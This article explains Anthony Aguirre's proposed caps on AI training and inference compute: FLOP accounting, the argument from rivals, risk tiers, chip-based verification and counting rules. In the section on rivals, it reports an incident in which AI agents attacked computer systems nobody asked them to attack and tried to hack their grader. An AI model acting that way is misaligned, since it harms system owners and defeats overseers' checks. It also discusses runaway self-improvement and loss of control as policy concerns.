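# Hard caps on training and inference compute as a way to prevent autonomous general AI

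## Compute, AI ability and the argument from rivals

A compute cap is a legal limit on how much computation anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or on how fast anyone may run one. "Compute" means both the computation and the chips that supply it. Advocates want to stop developers from building AI that could act on its own, at an expert's level, across most kinds of intellectual work, because they doubt that people could control it. The best-known proposal comes from the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. His *Keep the Future Human* (2025) would forbid training that takes more than 10^27 arithmetic operations and bar any AI system from running at more than 10^20 operations per second. Whether such limits could work depends on what those numbers measure and on whether a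 country would accept them when its rivals might not.

### Training, inference and the counting of operations

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, which use very large sets of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output through long chains of multiplications and additions. Developers start with random weights, have the network attempt a task, compute a score for how badly it did (the "loss"), and shift each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In image recognition, for example, the network assigns a probability to each possible label, and developers adjust the weights to make the correct label more probable next time. Training repeats these steps an enormous number of times.

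Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the first large run, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast body of text. In post-training, developers refine the model on smaller sets of examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as solving a mathematics problem or writing code, and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Inference is the running of the finished model to produce outputs.

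Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Chips work faster on numbers with fewer digits, sometimes by a factor of ten or more, so a count means little without a stated precision. Aguirre uses 16-bit numbers as his standard. His training cap limits the total number of operations, while his inference cap limits speed, measured in operations per second (FLOP/s).

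The total for a training run is a product of four numbers:

total FLOP = number of chips × top speed of each chip in FLOP/s × seconds × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' top speed that the run achieves. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip with a top speed of 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Its successor, the H100, reaches about 10^15 FLOP/s, so a thousand H100s reach 10^18 FLOP/s. Four months contain about 10^7 seconds, so at full use those thousand chips can perform about 10^25 FLOP in that time. Real clusters fall well short of full use. At 40 per cent utilisation, the same job would take a thousand chips ten months, or 2,500 chips four months. Aguirre puts the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Heim and Koessler estimate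 that renting the chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million at 2024 prices, on optimistic assumptions, and ten times that for 10^26.

For inference, speed is the more useful measure, because the same model can work at human speed or much faster depending on the chips it runs on. Aguirre estimates, very roughly, that a model like GPT-4 needs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s to keep up with human thought, which he puts at about seven tokens a second. That looks high, because producing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition for each weight in use, so a model with 405 billion weights should need only about 6 × 10^12 FLOP/s at that pace. Chips that serve a single user sit idle much of the time while weights arrive from memory, which may explain part of the difference.

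Faster inference can also produce better answers. Since late 2024 developers have trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before they reply. On a test of doctoral-level science questions, OpenAI's o1 and o3, two early models of this kind, scored 78 and 88 per cent, against 56 per cent for the company's GPT-4o and about 70 per cent for human experts. Some of that gain came from post-training, so the scores do not isolate the effect of longer reasoning. Still, they show why a cap on training compute alone would leave some gains in ability unchecked, and why Aguirre also wants to cap how fast models run.

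### Compute as a proxy for ability, and ability as a proxy for risk

The case for limiting compute starts with researchers' finding that loss falls along a smooth, predictable curve, called a scaling law, as developers use more compute for pre-training. Lower loss has tended to go with better performance on tasks people care about, such as answering questions or writing programs. Companies acted on this, and by Heim and Koessler's account, the compute used in notable training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010.

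Compute predicts a model's loss better than loss predicts its abilities, though, and abilities predict risk less well still. Some abilities appear to jump while loss declines gradually, partly because many tests give credit only for an exactly right answer. On a few tasks, larger models did worse than smaller ones, at least for a while. Post-training further weakens the relationship between loss and ability. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that it can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, although in 2024 it usually used around 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic, calls loss an excellent tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training, but loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning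 that then teaches the model to solve science problems and write code. Better training methods also keep lowering the compute that any given ability requires.

The risk from a model's abilities depends as much on the world as on the model. It depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether it helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope when something fails. A small system can also be powerful in its own field. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, used about one hundred-thousandth as much training compute as GPT-4, according to Aguirre. He would apply stricter rules to an expert system for virology even if it could do nothing else.

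The main reason to regulate compute despite these weaknesses is that better measures are much harder to use. A developer can calculate a run's compute before it begins, when a regulator can still intervene. Outsiders can check the figure from chip use without seeing the model or its data. A developer using a given set of methods cannot reduce compute without also reducing the model's ability, but it might well tune a model to score low on a particular test. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is a good first filter for picking out models worth a closer look, but that it should not by itself determine which safety measures a developer must take.

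Their conclusion concerns reporting thresholds. A developer that exceeds a reporting threshold for compute, like the one in the European Union's AI Act, must notify a regulator or meet other duties but may proceed, whereas a hard cap forbids anyone to exceed it. If the proxy is wrong about a harmless model, the developer has to do some extra paperwork and testing under a threshold, but can't build the model under a cap.

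### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Developers often describe their goal as "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, a term with no settled meaning. Aguirre uses AGI to mean autonomous general intelligence, and a cap is supposed to prevent systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy is independence of action, which a bot that bids in auctions has, though it can do little else. Generality is breadth of scope. A small language model can address almost any subject, but without much skill and without acting on its own. Aguirre defines intelligence as competence at cognitive tasks. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, had a great deal of it in one narrow domain.

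Many useful systems combine two of the three properties. A self-driving car is autonomous and competent but narrow. A personal assistant with modest abilities may be general and autonomous. A system that answers expert questions in any field but takes no action is general and highly competent. Aguirre calls such systems "tool AI", which he defines as AI that lacks at least one of the properties or that people can reliably control. He considers a system controlled if humans make the important decisions and, when it acts alone, its makers can state and justify the probability of failure, as engineers do for aircraft.

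An autonomous general AI, with all three properties at an expert's level, would be different in kind. Aguirre imagines one in a research hospital that analyses all incoming patient data, keeps up with every new medical paper, designs treatments, manages clinical trials and schedules staff, each at least as well as the hospital's top specialists. In March 2025 he wrote that only humans combined the three properties. He and others use the term "superintelligence" for a further step, AI that is far more capable than people at nearly everything.

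Compute is a partial indicator of a system's competence, a weaker one of its generality, and a very weak one of its autonomy, which developers can add to a finished model with ordinary software that connects it to tools and feeds its outputs back in as inputs. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. In his chapter *How to not build AGI*, he also calls a compute limit "a somewhat blunt tool" that, unless it is quite low, probably will not prevent AGI powerful enough to disrupt society. He expects the caps mainly to block superintelligence, and wants legal liability and licensing to deal with less capable systems.

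### The argument from rivals

Proposals to restrain AI development meet the objection that rivals will not restrain themselves. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, rejected a moratorium on AI development "because then we will lose our edge to China", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). The same objection applies to a cap on compute.

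Much of the argument from rivals is about winning the race to AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), two philosophers who reject this reasoning, reconstruct it in *Against racing to AGI* from four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon; whoever controls it while competitors do not will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else; a nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage; and some other country is already racing for AGI or soon will be.

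The argument from defence applies even if no one can dominate the world with AI. A rival's autonomous systems might still break into power grids or help to design weapons faster than human defenders could respond. If only comparable AI can stop such systems, even a cautious country has to build it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses both arguments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states must not build AI first. He also expects well-built systems to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. His company sells such systems, which is a reason to weigh his view carefully, though people with no such stake hold it too.

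Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. Each side prefers outcomes with higher numbers.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. Racing gets A 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

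A cap is meant to rule out the two outcomes in which one side races alone. If everyone stays below the same line, no one gains the advantage and no one faces an autonomous system that only another such system could stop. Aguirre would begin with separate decisions by at least the United States and China not to build superintelligence, followed by an international agreement with verification strong enough to assure each party that the others are complying. The agreement depends mainly on verification, because a side that breaks a bare promise still gets 4. If inspectors catch a cheat early with probability *p*, and both sides then race and get 2, cheating yields 4 − 2*p* on average. That exceeds the 3 from compliance only if *p* is below one half. The numbers in the table merely rank the outcomes, so one half has no significance in itself. But the honest side gets 0 whenever a cheat goes undetected,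 and it would surely want a much higher chance of detection before it signed.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the table. They argue that racing raises the risk of catastrophe even for the winner, because haste makes developers more likely to lose control of what they build and a rival that fears domination has a motive to attack first. A government that believed this would prefer mutual restraint to racing alone, so it would have no reason to cheat on a partner it trusted, though it might still race out of fear that the other side would. Aguirre sees a precedent in the late Cold War, when the superpowers came to understand that even an unanswered nuclear attack would ruin the attacker, and later agreed to reduce their arms. On this view a cap is easier to make work, because it has to reassure governments that already want to hold back. The argument depends heavily on whether people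 can control very advanced AI, which Aguirre thinks is close to impossible for superintelligence and Amodei thinks is achievable with enough care.

Governments may keep racing even if they accept the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials afraid of falling behind a rival could come to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control. Events in 2026 have made some people more cautious. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes a swarm of AI agents that attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The incident helped persuade him that companies should slow down and that democratic governments should seek coordination with authoritarian ones as far as they can verify compliance, though he still opposes a halt.

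Slowing down may also do less harm to a country's lead than the argument from rivals assumes. In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States can run AI research below full speed without losing its lead, because its real advantage is having about nine times China's AI compute rather than being a few months ahead in research. This argument supports a slower pace but applies poorly to a fixed ceiling, because under a hard cap the country with nine times the chips could run many more systems than its rival but could not train a larger one.

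## The caps proposed in Keep the Future Human

Aguirre's compute caps are one of four measures he proposes in *Keep the Future Human*. He also wants developers to report the compute they use, courts to hold the makers of autonomous general AI strictly liable for harm, and regulators to sort AI systems into tiers, with tougher safety rules for riskier systems. Unlike the other three measures, the caps require no judgement about what a system can do.

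### The numbers and where they came from

Keep the Future Human would require developers to report any model that takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train or runs at more than 10^18 FLOP/s. Developers would at first send a regulator good-faith estimates of compute every quarter, and later attach to each of the model's outputs a cryptographic proof of the compute used. A standards body such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology would write the rules for counting compute. Governments would forbid any model that exceeds 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP/s when running.

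About a thousand H100s running at full speed reach the inference rate that triggers reporting, and about 100,000 reach the cap. Aguirre says that 100 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, worth about $5 million in early 2025, would also trigger reporting, though he seems to be counting arithmetic less precise than his 16-bit standard. Reporting would therefore extend well beyond the largest developers. Four months at the reporting rate add up to 10^25 FLOP, the training threshold for reporting, and four months at the capped rate add up to 10^27 FLOP, the training cap.

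This relationship is recent. Aguirre published versions of the essay in November 2023, September 2024 and March 2025, and raised the caps over that period.

| Version | Training cap | Inference cap | Developers register training runs above |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Left open; an example uses 10^25 FLOP | Left open; an example uses 10^16 FLOP/s | 1 per cent of the cap |
| September 2024 | 10^26 FLOP | 10^16 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP |
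| March 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP |

In six months the proposed training cap rose tenfold and the inference cap ten-thousandfold. Aguirre briefly explains that he set the training cap at 10^27 FLOP because that was more than anyone had yet used to train an AI system, and says a larger or smaller number might turn out to be justified as people learn how ability grows with compute. So he based the number on existing systems, without identifying a level at which AI becomes dangerous.

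In the 2024 version, he had defended this way of choosing a cap by arguing that nobody knows how far AI can advance before people lose control of it. That might happen with the next generation of systems or the one after. He also argued that waiting makes the race harder to interrupt, and that once a developer has paid for a powerful system, it will be under great pressure to use it, while others will be tempted to steal it. These are good reasons to stop early, but they don't explain why the cap should be 10^27 rather than 10^26. They are also reasons against raising the cap as the largest models grow, which is roughly what happened between the two versions.

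Aguirre gives no direct reason for the inference cap, but two of his estimates match it closely and may explain it. The 2024 cap equals the top of his range for a model like GPT-4 working at human speed. In the 2025 version, he estimates that OpenAI's o3 used 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each puzzle in ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning. A competent person solves such a puzzle in perhaps 10 to 100 seconds, so o3 would need about 10^20 FLOP/s, the current cap, to match human speed.

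The aim is probably for the best systems to work at about human speed. In 2024 Aguirre argued that people cannot stay meaningfully involved in a system that runs much faster than they do. But the higher cap holds AI to human speed only if the AI uses as much compute to reason as o3 did. If a model needs only 10^16 FLOP/s to keep pace with a person, 10^20 FLOP/s is enough to run ten thousand copies. Whether those copies would count as one system depends on the counting rules.

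### Superintelligence and the AI below it

Aguirre separates developments that governments must prohibit from those they must manage. The main one to prohibit is a runaway to superintelligence, in which an AGI designs a better version of itself, that version designs a better one still, and competition keeps developers from stopping the process. Prohibitions need precise definitions that inspectors can check, so he wants numerical limits here and would accept less precise rules elsewhere.

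The caps would hinder runaway self-improvement by limiting both the compute used to train each new version and the speed of the AI designing it. Neither limit stops improvements that need no extra compute, such as better training methods, so an AGI might still improve itself a good deal under the caps. Aguirre says only that they can "likely" prevent runaway superintelligence.

He is less hopeful about preventing AGI itself. He thinks only quite a low cap would be likely to prevent a disruptive AGI, and the proposed caps are not low, since they are set above every existing model. Yet in the caption to his summary diagram, he credits the caps with "avoiding full AGI" as well. The two statements are compatible only because he defines full AGI as AI that performs essentially every human cognitive task at least as well as the top experts, which no single person can do. An AI that could do most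 expert work on its own, including breaking into computer networks, would not meet this definition and might be well under the caps.

To deal with such systems, Aguirre relies first on liability, because it can take effect quickly. The European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years to come into force after it was proposed. AI developers are already liable for some harms, so a legislature would only need to clarify and extend the rules. Under ordinary US law, a victim usually has to show that a particular party was at fault. Aguirre thinks this would often be impossible with advanced AI, because many companies contribute to a system that none of them fully understands. Even a successful lawsuit might take years and end in a fine too small to matter to a large company.

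Aguirre would therefore make liability strict for systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable. Their developers and hosts would have to pay for harm even if they had taken care, as the owner of a wild animal or a carrier of explosives does. Liability would also be joint and several, so each responsible company could be made to pay for all the harm, and the companies would settle their shares among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties for the worst cases. A judge could also order a company to stop work that clearly endangered the public. Aguirre hopes this liability would keep companies from building full AGI until they could make it trustworthy and controllable.

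A developer could return to ordinary liability by qualifying for a safe harbour. It would have to show that its system was one of the following:

- weak, meaning below expert level at its intended tasks;
- narrow, meaning designed for a fixed and quite limited range of tasks;
- passive, meaning barely able to act or work through a complex task without a person, even after modest modification;
- safe, secure and controllable, with a guarantee or a risk analysis to support the claim.

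The developer would set out its evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its purpose. A government agency or an accredited auditor would have to approve the safety case.

A system could also be exempt from strict liability if it used little compute. Its developer would need only a credible estimate that it stayed below a threshold at least ten times lower than the caps, which means no more than 10^26 FLOP for training and 10^19 FLOP/s for inference. This exemption fits badly with the rest of the scheme, because an efficiently trained AI could be autonomous, general and expert and still avoid strict liability. Better training methods will make such systems easier to build.

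The safety tiers would cover that AI, because the tier of any system within the caps depends on what the system can do. Aguirre labels the tiers RT-0 to RT-4, for "risk tier".

| Tier | Systems covered | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; may need an approved safety case |
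| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees bounded risk, plus further requirements such as a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| RT-4 | Above either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap |

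In Aguirre's examples, GPT-4 is strong only in generality and AlphaFold only in intelligence. He rates o3 as strong in intelligence, and since it covers about as many subjects as GPT-4, it would presumably belong in at least RT-2. A system also counts as strongly autonomous if someone can easily make it carry out long tasks without much human oversight. A company that sold an expert-level general model without tools, leaving customers to add them, would therefore still need approval under RT-3.

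RT-3 is the part of the package most relevant to autonomous general AI, and it allows a developer to build such AI once the authorities are satisfied. Aguirre regards this kind of regulation as the lasting solution and compares it to the oversight of aircraft and medicines. He accepts that liability is ultimately the wrong tool for preventing large-scale harm, but keeps it in his programme. Discussing a later essay series, *A Better Path for AI*, on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, he argued for purpose-built tools under human control, backed by liability, limits on access, external guardrails and international cooperation.

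### From a US pause to an international agency

In an appendix to the 2025 version, Aguirre gives an example of how governments could bring in the caps. First, the US executive branch would cite national security and ask companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The request would go to every company based in the United States, doing business there or using chips made there. The US government would urge other countries to do the same and warn that it might lift the pause if they refused. In 2024 Aguirre admitted that it was unclear how such a request could be enforced, but he expected most companies to comply, even if they complained.

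*Keep the Future Human* proposes that the United States build an oversight system within about a year. Companies would register every training run above 10^25 FLOP in a government database. A 2023 executive order, since rescinded, had required something similar above 10^26. Chip makers would also have to control how customers used their chips. Any cluster of closely connected chips capable of 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing, and the governor would receive data on how much computing the chips had done. The chip maker, or a body that included it, would report the totals to the government, which could compare them with the database to look for large unregistered computations.

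The United States, China and any other countries that make advanced chips would then negotiate an agreement and set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Each member would hold its own chip makers to rules at least as strict as the American ones, and the new agency would receive the same reports as national regulators. Members would use export controls to keep advanced chips from countries that stayed out, and would offer technical help to those that joined.

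In the last step, the chips would report directly to the agency, and the members would agree on limits and write them into national law. The agency could later lower the caps to make up for better algorithms, or raise them if developers offered something like a proof of safety. In the 2024 version, Aguirre wrote explicitly that the agency's final sanction would be to refuse permission for any computation above the limit.

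In this example, governments build the means of checking compliance before a cap legally binds anyone. This order helps because the United States could develop and test the equipment without China's agreement, and negotiators would have a working system to discuss. But until the last step, the cap would only be a request in the United States, and elsewhere it would rely on persuasion at best. The pause would depend on goodwill for at least a year, and probably much longer, because the United States and China would have to conclude a treaty on a technology that both consider vital.

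### Feasibility, lost benefits and surveillance

*We must not build AI to replace humans*, the home page of Keep the Future Human, describes the four measures as "all politically feasible and possible with today's technology". It carries endorsements from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the former US congressman Brad Carson and the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier. In 2024 Aguirre judged the compute scheme "outside the current window of discourse", though he thought wider understanding of the danger could create the political will. Mike Johnson's rejection of a moratorium in September 2026 suggests that this earlier judgement was more accurate, at least in Washington.

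A more basic objection is that a cap would delay the benefits of advanced AI, above all in medicine. Aguirre replies that the world would lose surprisingly little, because many of the most capable scientific systems are narrow and need far less compute than the caps allow. A developer could also spend half its budget on a general model and the other half on training it to be superhuman in a narrower field. He accepts that cures for some diseases would take longer and that this is a real loss, but he thinks the delay is justified because people can always build AGI later, when they know how to do so safely, and almost everyone will still benefit. That last claim overlooks people who would die during the delay from diseases that advanced AI could have cured. The case for waiting therefore depends on how long the delay lasts and how likely a catastrophe would otherwise be.

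Others will object to chips that report on their owners. Aguirre answers that the chips could report only the amount of computation, without access to data or models, and that outsiders could inspect the software to confirm this. He admits that government control over large-scale computing would look much like nationalisation, but considers it safer than governments merging with AI companies and nationalising the most powerful AI itself.

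The rules would also affect more people as chips improved. In 2024 Aguirre estimated that a top gaming card, which then ran at 3.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, could reach his inference limit of 10^16 FLOP/s in about a decade if the price of a given level of performance kept falling by 30 per cent a year. On the same trend, a single card would take more than twenty years to reach the 10^18 FLOP/s at which the 2025 version requires a governor's permission. The higher thresholds therefore exempt home computers for longer, but they also allow much more powerful AI.

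Opponents of slowing AI down also warn of an overhang, the unused potential for progress that builds up under a limit. While a cap holds, companies make more and better chips and researchers find better methods. If the cap then fails, developers could use all of these at once, and society would have less time to adapt than if progress had been gradual. Aguirre's agency could lower the cap as methods improve, but it would have to keep persuading governments to give up training runs they had previously been allowed, and the overhang in chips would remain.

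### The case for restraint in five premises

Aguirre doesn't set out his argument in numbered steps, and competition between countries is only one of his concerns. As an answer to the argument from rivals, his case can be reconstructed like this:

1. Developers and inspectors can count compute by agreed rules.
2. The AI that the cap is meant to prevent needs more compute than the cap allows.
3. This will stay true for long enough to matter.
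4. Permission rules and controls on chips can stop anyone from exceeding the cap.
5. The cap binds rivals too, or others catch them in time if they break it.

Therefore no country needs autonomous general AI to defend itself against a rival's.

Aguirre is confident that people can count compute and enforce a limit on it. He thinks auditors will face little ambiguity once they have good rules. He also thinks governments can check compliance through a handful of large companies, because few firms make advanced chips.

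He has more doubts about how long a cap would work. He cites a study that found the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, an AI that needs ten times the cap today would fit under it in about two and a half years. If the most capable systems improved as quickly, he writes, a compute limit would not be useful for very long. He still thinks a cap is worth having, because it would give people more time and because the institutions built to enforce it could later support a more durable limit.

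Aguirre's argument about rivals depends heavily on what governments themselves want. He points out that armies have chosen on their own not to create cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, although they probably could. He concedes that outsiders have a poor record of stopping a major power from developing a technology it badly wants. The comparison helps his case only if governments come to see superintelligence as something they would not want even if they could get it first. Many officials regard AI as the key to the next century, while few have ever regarded cloned soldiers that way.

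The argument's biggest problem is its premise that the AI in question needs more compute than the cap allows. Aguirre defends this premise for superintelligence but largely gives it up for less powerful AGI. If he is right about both, the argument shows only that no country needs superintelligence to protect itself from a rival's superintelligence. A rival could still train autonomous AI within the caps and use it to search around the clock for weaknesses in power grids and banks. A defender might reasonably want similar AI to find and repair those weaknesses first.

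Aguirre would rather make the targets harder to attack. He wants the US government to pay for a national effort to rewrite existing software so that it is provably secure, using AI tools for much of the rewriting. This could greatly reduce defenders' need for autonomous AI, but it would take years, and critical systems would remain exposed in the meantime.

To reach the broader conclusion, a supporter of caps has to show that dangerous autonomous AI needs more than 10^27 FLOP, choose a much lower cap, or rely on liability and licensing to prevent what the cap allows. Liability and licensing might well restrain an American company, but the threat of a lawsuit would do little to deter a foreign army. Aguirre wants countries to coordinate their safety rules, but the international agency in his example has firm powers only over compute. It would at most help set minimum safety standards for AI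 below the caps, and each government would decide what its own laboratories could build.

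## What would count toward a training cap and an inference cap

Adding up the operations in a training run is routine, but deciding which operations to count toward a given model is harder. A developer may start from an older model's weights, train on text generated by another model, discard nine of every ten training attempts and have an AI write the training code. The same model can count as 5 × 10^25 FLOP under one rule and more than ten times that under another, so the choice of rule can determine whether the model is legal under a hard cap.

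### Four definitions

Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* set out the proposal's counting rules in four definitions:

- The compute causal graph of an AI output is the set of all digital computations that could have changed the output if their results had been different.
- Training Compute is the total compute in a neural network's causal graph, including data preparation, training, fine-tuning and any other computation.
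- Output Compute is the total compute in the causal graph of a particular output, including the Training Compute of every network that contributed to it.
- Inference Compute Rate is the rate at which Output Compute rises over a series of outputs. To find it, an auditor divides the compute that went into the latest output by the time since the previous one.

The causal graph traces an output back through the model's training to its data. If another AI produced some of the data, the graph continues through that AI's training, and it stops only where a person "has provided a significant change to the input". A developer may leave out a computation only with a clear reason to believe that it had no effect on the output. Because the graph is a set, each computation counts once, even if it influenced the output in several ways. For a single network trained only on human-made data, Training Compute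 is the figure that developers usually report.

Aguirre is inconsistent about which total the cap limits. His list of provisions limits "the total compute going into any AI model output", which is Output Compute, while the appendixes apply the 10^27 limit to Training Compute. Suppose one model drafts an answer and a separately trained model checks it, and each took 6 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Both models are within a cap on Training Compute, but their answer has an Output Compute of 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, which exceeds the limit if the cap applies to Output Compute.

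Output Compute also keeps growing while a system runs, because each output can depend on all the earlier ones. If the cap applied to Output Compute, a system running at 10^20 FLOP/s would add 10^27 FLOP in about four months and then have to stop, however little compute went into its training. Aguirre seems unlikely to want that, and elsewhere he describes the cap as a limit on the computation that goes into a neural network, so he probably means a cap on Training Compute.

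### Hard cases for the training cap

A fine-tuned model's Training Compute is the original model's Training Compute plus the compute used for fine-tuning and for preparing the fine-tuning data. A company that takes a model with a Training Compute of 9 × 10^26 FLOP and uses another 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to fine-tune it exceeds the cap, even if a different company trained the original. Anyone who builds on an existing model therefore has to know how much compute went into it.

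In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The student's training total includes both models' training runs and the compute the teacher uses to produce examples. Suppose the student's own run took 5 × 10^25 FLOP and the teacher's took 6 × 10^26. If the teacher uses 2 × 10^12 weights for each token, it needs about 4 × 10^12 FLOP per token, so processing 10^13 tokens for the student adds 4 × 10^25. The student's total is then 6.9 × 10^26 FLOP, almost fourteen times the compute used in its own run.

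A distilled student model also counts as more than its teacher, though it will usually be weaker. If the teacher took 9.6 × 10^26 FLOP, the student would count as 1.05 × 10^27, and the cap would forbid the student while allowing the teacher, which does nothing for safety. Counting the teacher's compute is useful mainly when the teacher is illegal. If a laboratory secretly trained a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP and distilled it, a rule that ignored teachers would let the laboratory sell the student openly as an ordinary small model.

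Synthetic data, meaning training data generated by an AI, is a bigger problem. Read literally, the definition counts the whole Training Compute of any model that wrote even a small part of the training data. A developer that trains on recent web pages will include some that GPT-4 wrote, and those pages could slightly change the new model's weights. The definition would then add GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP to the new model's total, along with the compute of every other model whose writing is in the data. Text from ten unrelated models of 10^26 FLOP each would use up the cap before training began.

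A regulator could avoid this by ignoring all data from before a certain date, or by counting a model's compute only if it generated more than a certain share of the data. Either cutoff would be arbitrary, but without one nobody could train a large model on the open web.

Under the appendixes, models that a developer trains and then discards "on the basis of human judgment" do not count. If a developer trains twenty versions of a model at 10^26 FLOP each and a researcher picks the best, the chosen model counts as 10^26 FLOP. If a program picks the version with the highest test score, all twenty count, and the chosen model is illegal at 2 × 10^27 FLOP. If a researcher looks briefly at the program's ranking and approves the top version, the case falls somewhere between these two.

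Treating people and programs differently makes some sense, because a person can compare perhaps a few dozen models, while a program can search through thousands and so turn a great deal of compute into a better result. But the distinction depends on what went on in a researcher's mind, which an inspector can't measure.

The definition seems to cover training code written by an earlier AI, though the appendixes contain no example of it. Different code would have produced a different model, so the earlier AI's Training Compute belongs in the new model's causal graph unless a person has changed the code significantly. Rewriting the code from scratch would presumably be enough to exclude that compute, but reading it and fixing a few lines before running it might not be.

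### Whether successive models add up

Under these definitions, a series of models can exceed the cap even if every training run is well below it. If a company trains a new model each year with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and each model writes much of the code and data for the next, the second model counts as 6 × 10^26 FLOP and the third as 9 × 10^26. The fourth would count as 1.2 × 10^27, which exceeds the cap, so the company could not lawfully train it.

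Inherited compute matters less while training runs are growing quickly. If every run is four times as large as the one before, all of a model's ancestors together add at most a third to the compute used in its own run (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 and so on). Once a cap stops runs from growing, each new generation may add as much as the last, and inherited compute soon makes up most of the total.

Carrying compute over from one model to the next helps with Aguirre's main aim, which is to prevent runaway self-improvement. A line of models that each design the next would then share a single budget of 10^27 FLOP. If the count restarted with each model, the line could continue forever with runs just under the cap, improving its methods each time.

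A company could still reset the count by having people rework both the code and the data that pass from one generation to the next. But trillions of tokens of synthetic data are far too many for people to revise, so the rule would push developers back toward human-made data. This may be the strongest practical effect of counting ancestry.

Checking a model's ancestry would require records from every company that contributed to it. A developer that buys another company's outputs can't normally see how much compute went into them. Aguirre's plan to attach a cryptographic proof of total compute to every output would help. But if two teacher models shared an ancestor, their totals would not be enough, because the developer would have to know about the overlap to avoid counting the ancestor's compute twice.

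### Narrower counting rules

Regulators and companies have so far preferred narrower rules. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include large AI developers, gives its recommendations in an *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count compute toward the reporting threshold in the EU's AI Act. Aguirre notes that the Forum's rules are less precise than his and leave more out.

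| What might count | Keep the Future Human | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training of a teacher model | Counts | No explicit rule | Does not count |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, with the training of the model that wrote it | No explicit rule | Counts, including rejected samples |
| Generating public synthetic data | Counts, with the training of the model that wrote it | No explicit rule | Does not count |
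| Discarded versions of the model | Count unless a person chose to discard them | Do not count | Do not count if they contribute only through what people learn |
| Training of a reward model, which scores another model's attempts | Counts | No explicit rule | Does not count |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Appears to count | Does not count | Does not count |

Under the Commission's guidelines, the total for the student in the earlier example is 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which combines the compute used to train it and the compute the teacher used to generate private data. If the developer publishes the data, the total falls to 5 × 10^25, because the Commission exempts public synthetic data, reasoning that it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. The Forum defines a model as something trained at least partly end to end, so it would probably treat the teacher as a separate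 model. The largest total for this student is nearly fourteen times the smallest.

The European Commission is stricter elsewhere. Its general principle is that, apart from the exemptions, developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's abilities. A developer that generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100, and one that merges the weights of several models must include the training of each. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. That threshold is reasonable for assigning paperwork, but as an exemption from a cap, it would let a company add 3 × 10^26 FLOP to a model already trained with 9 × 10^26.

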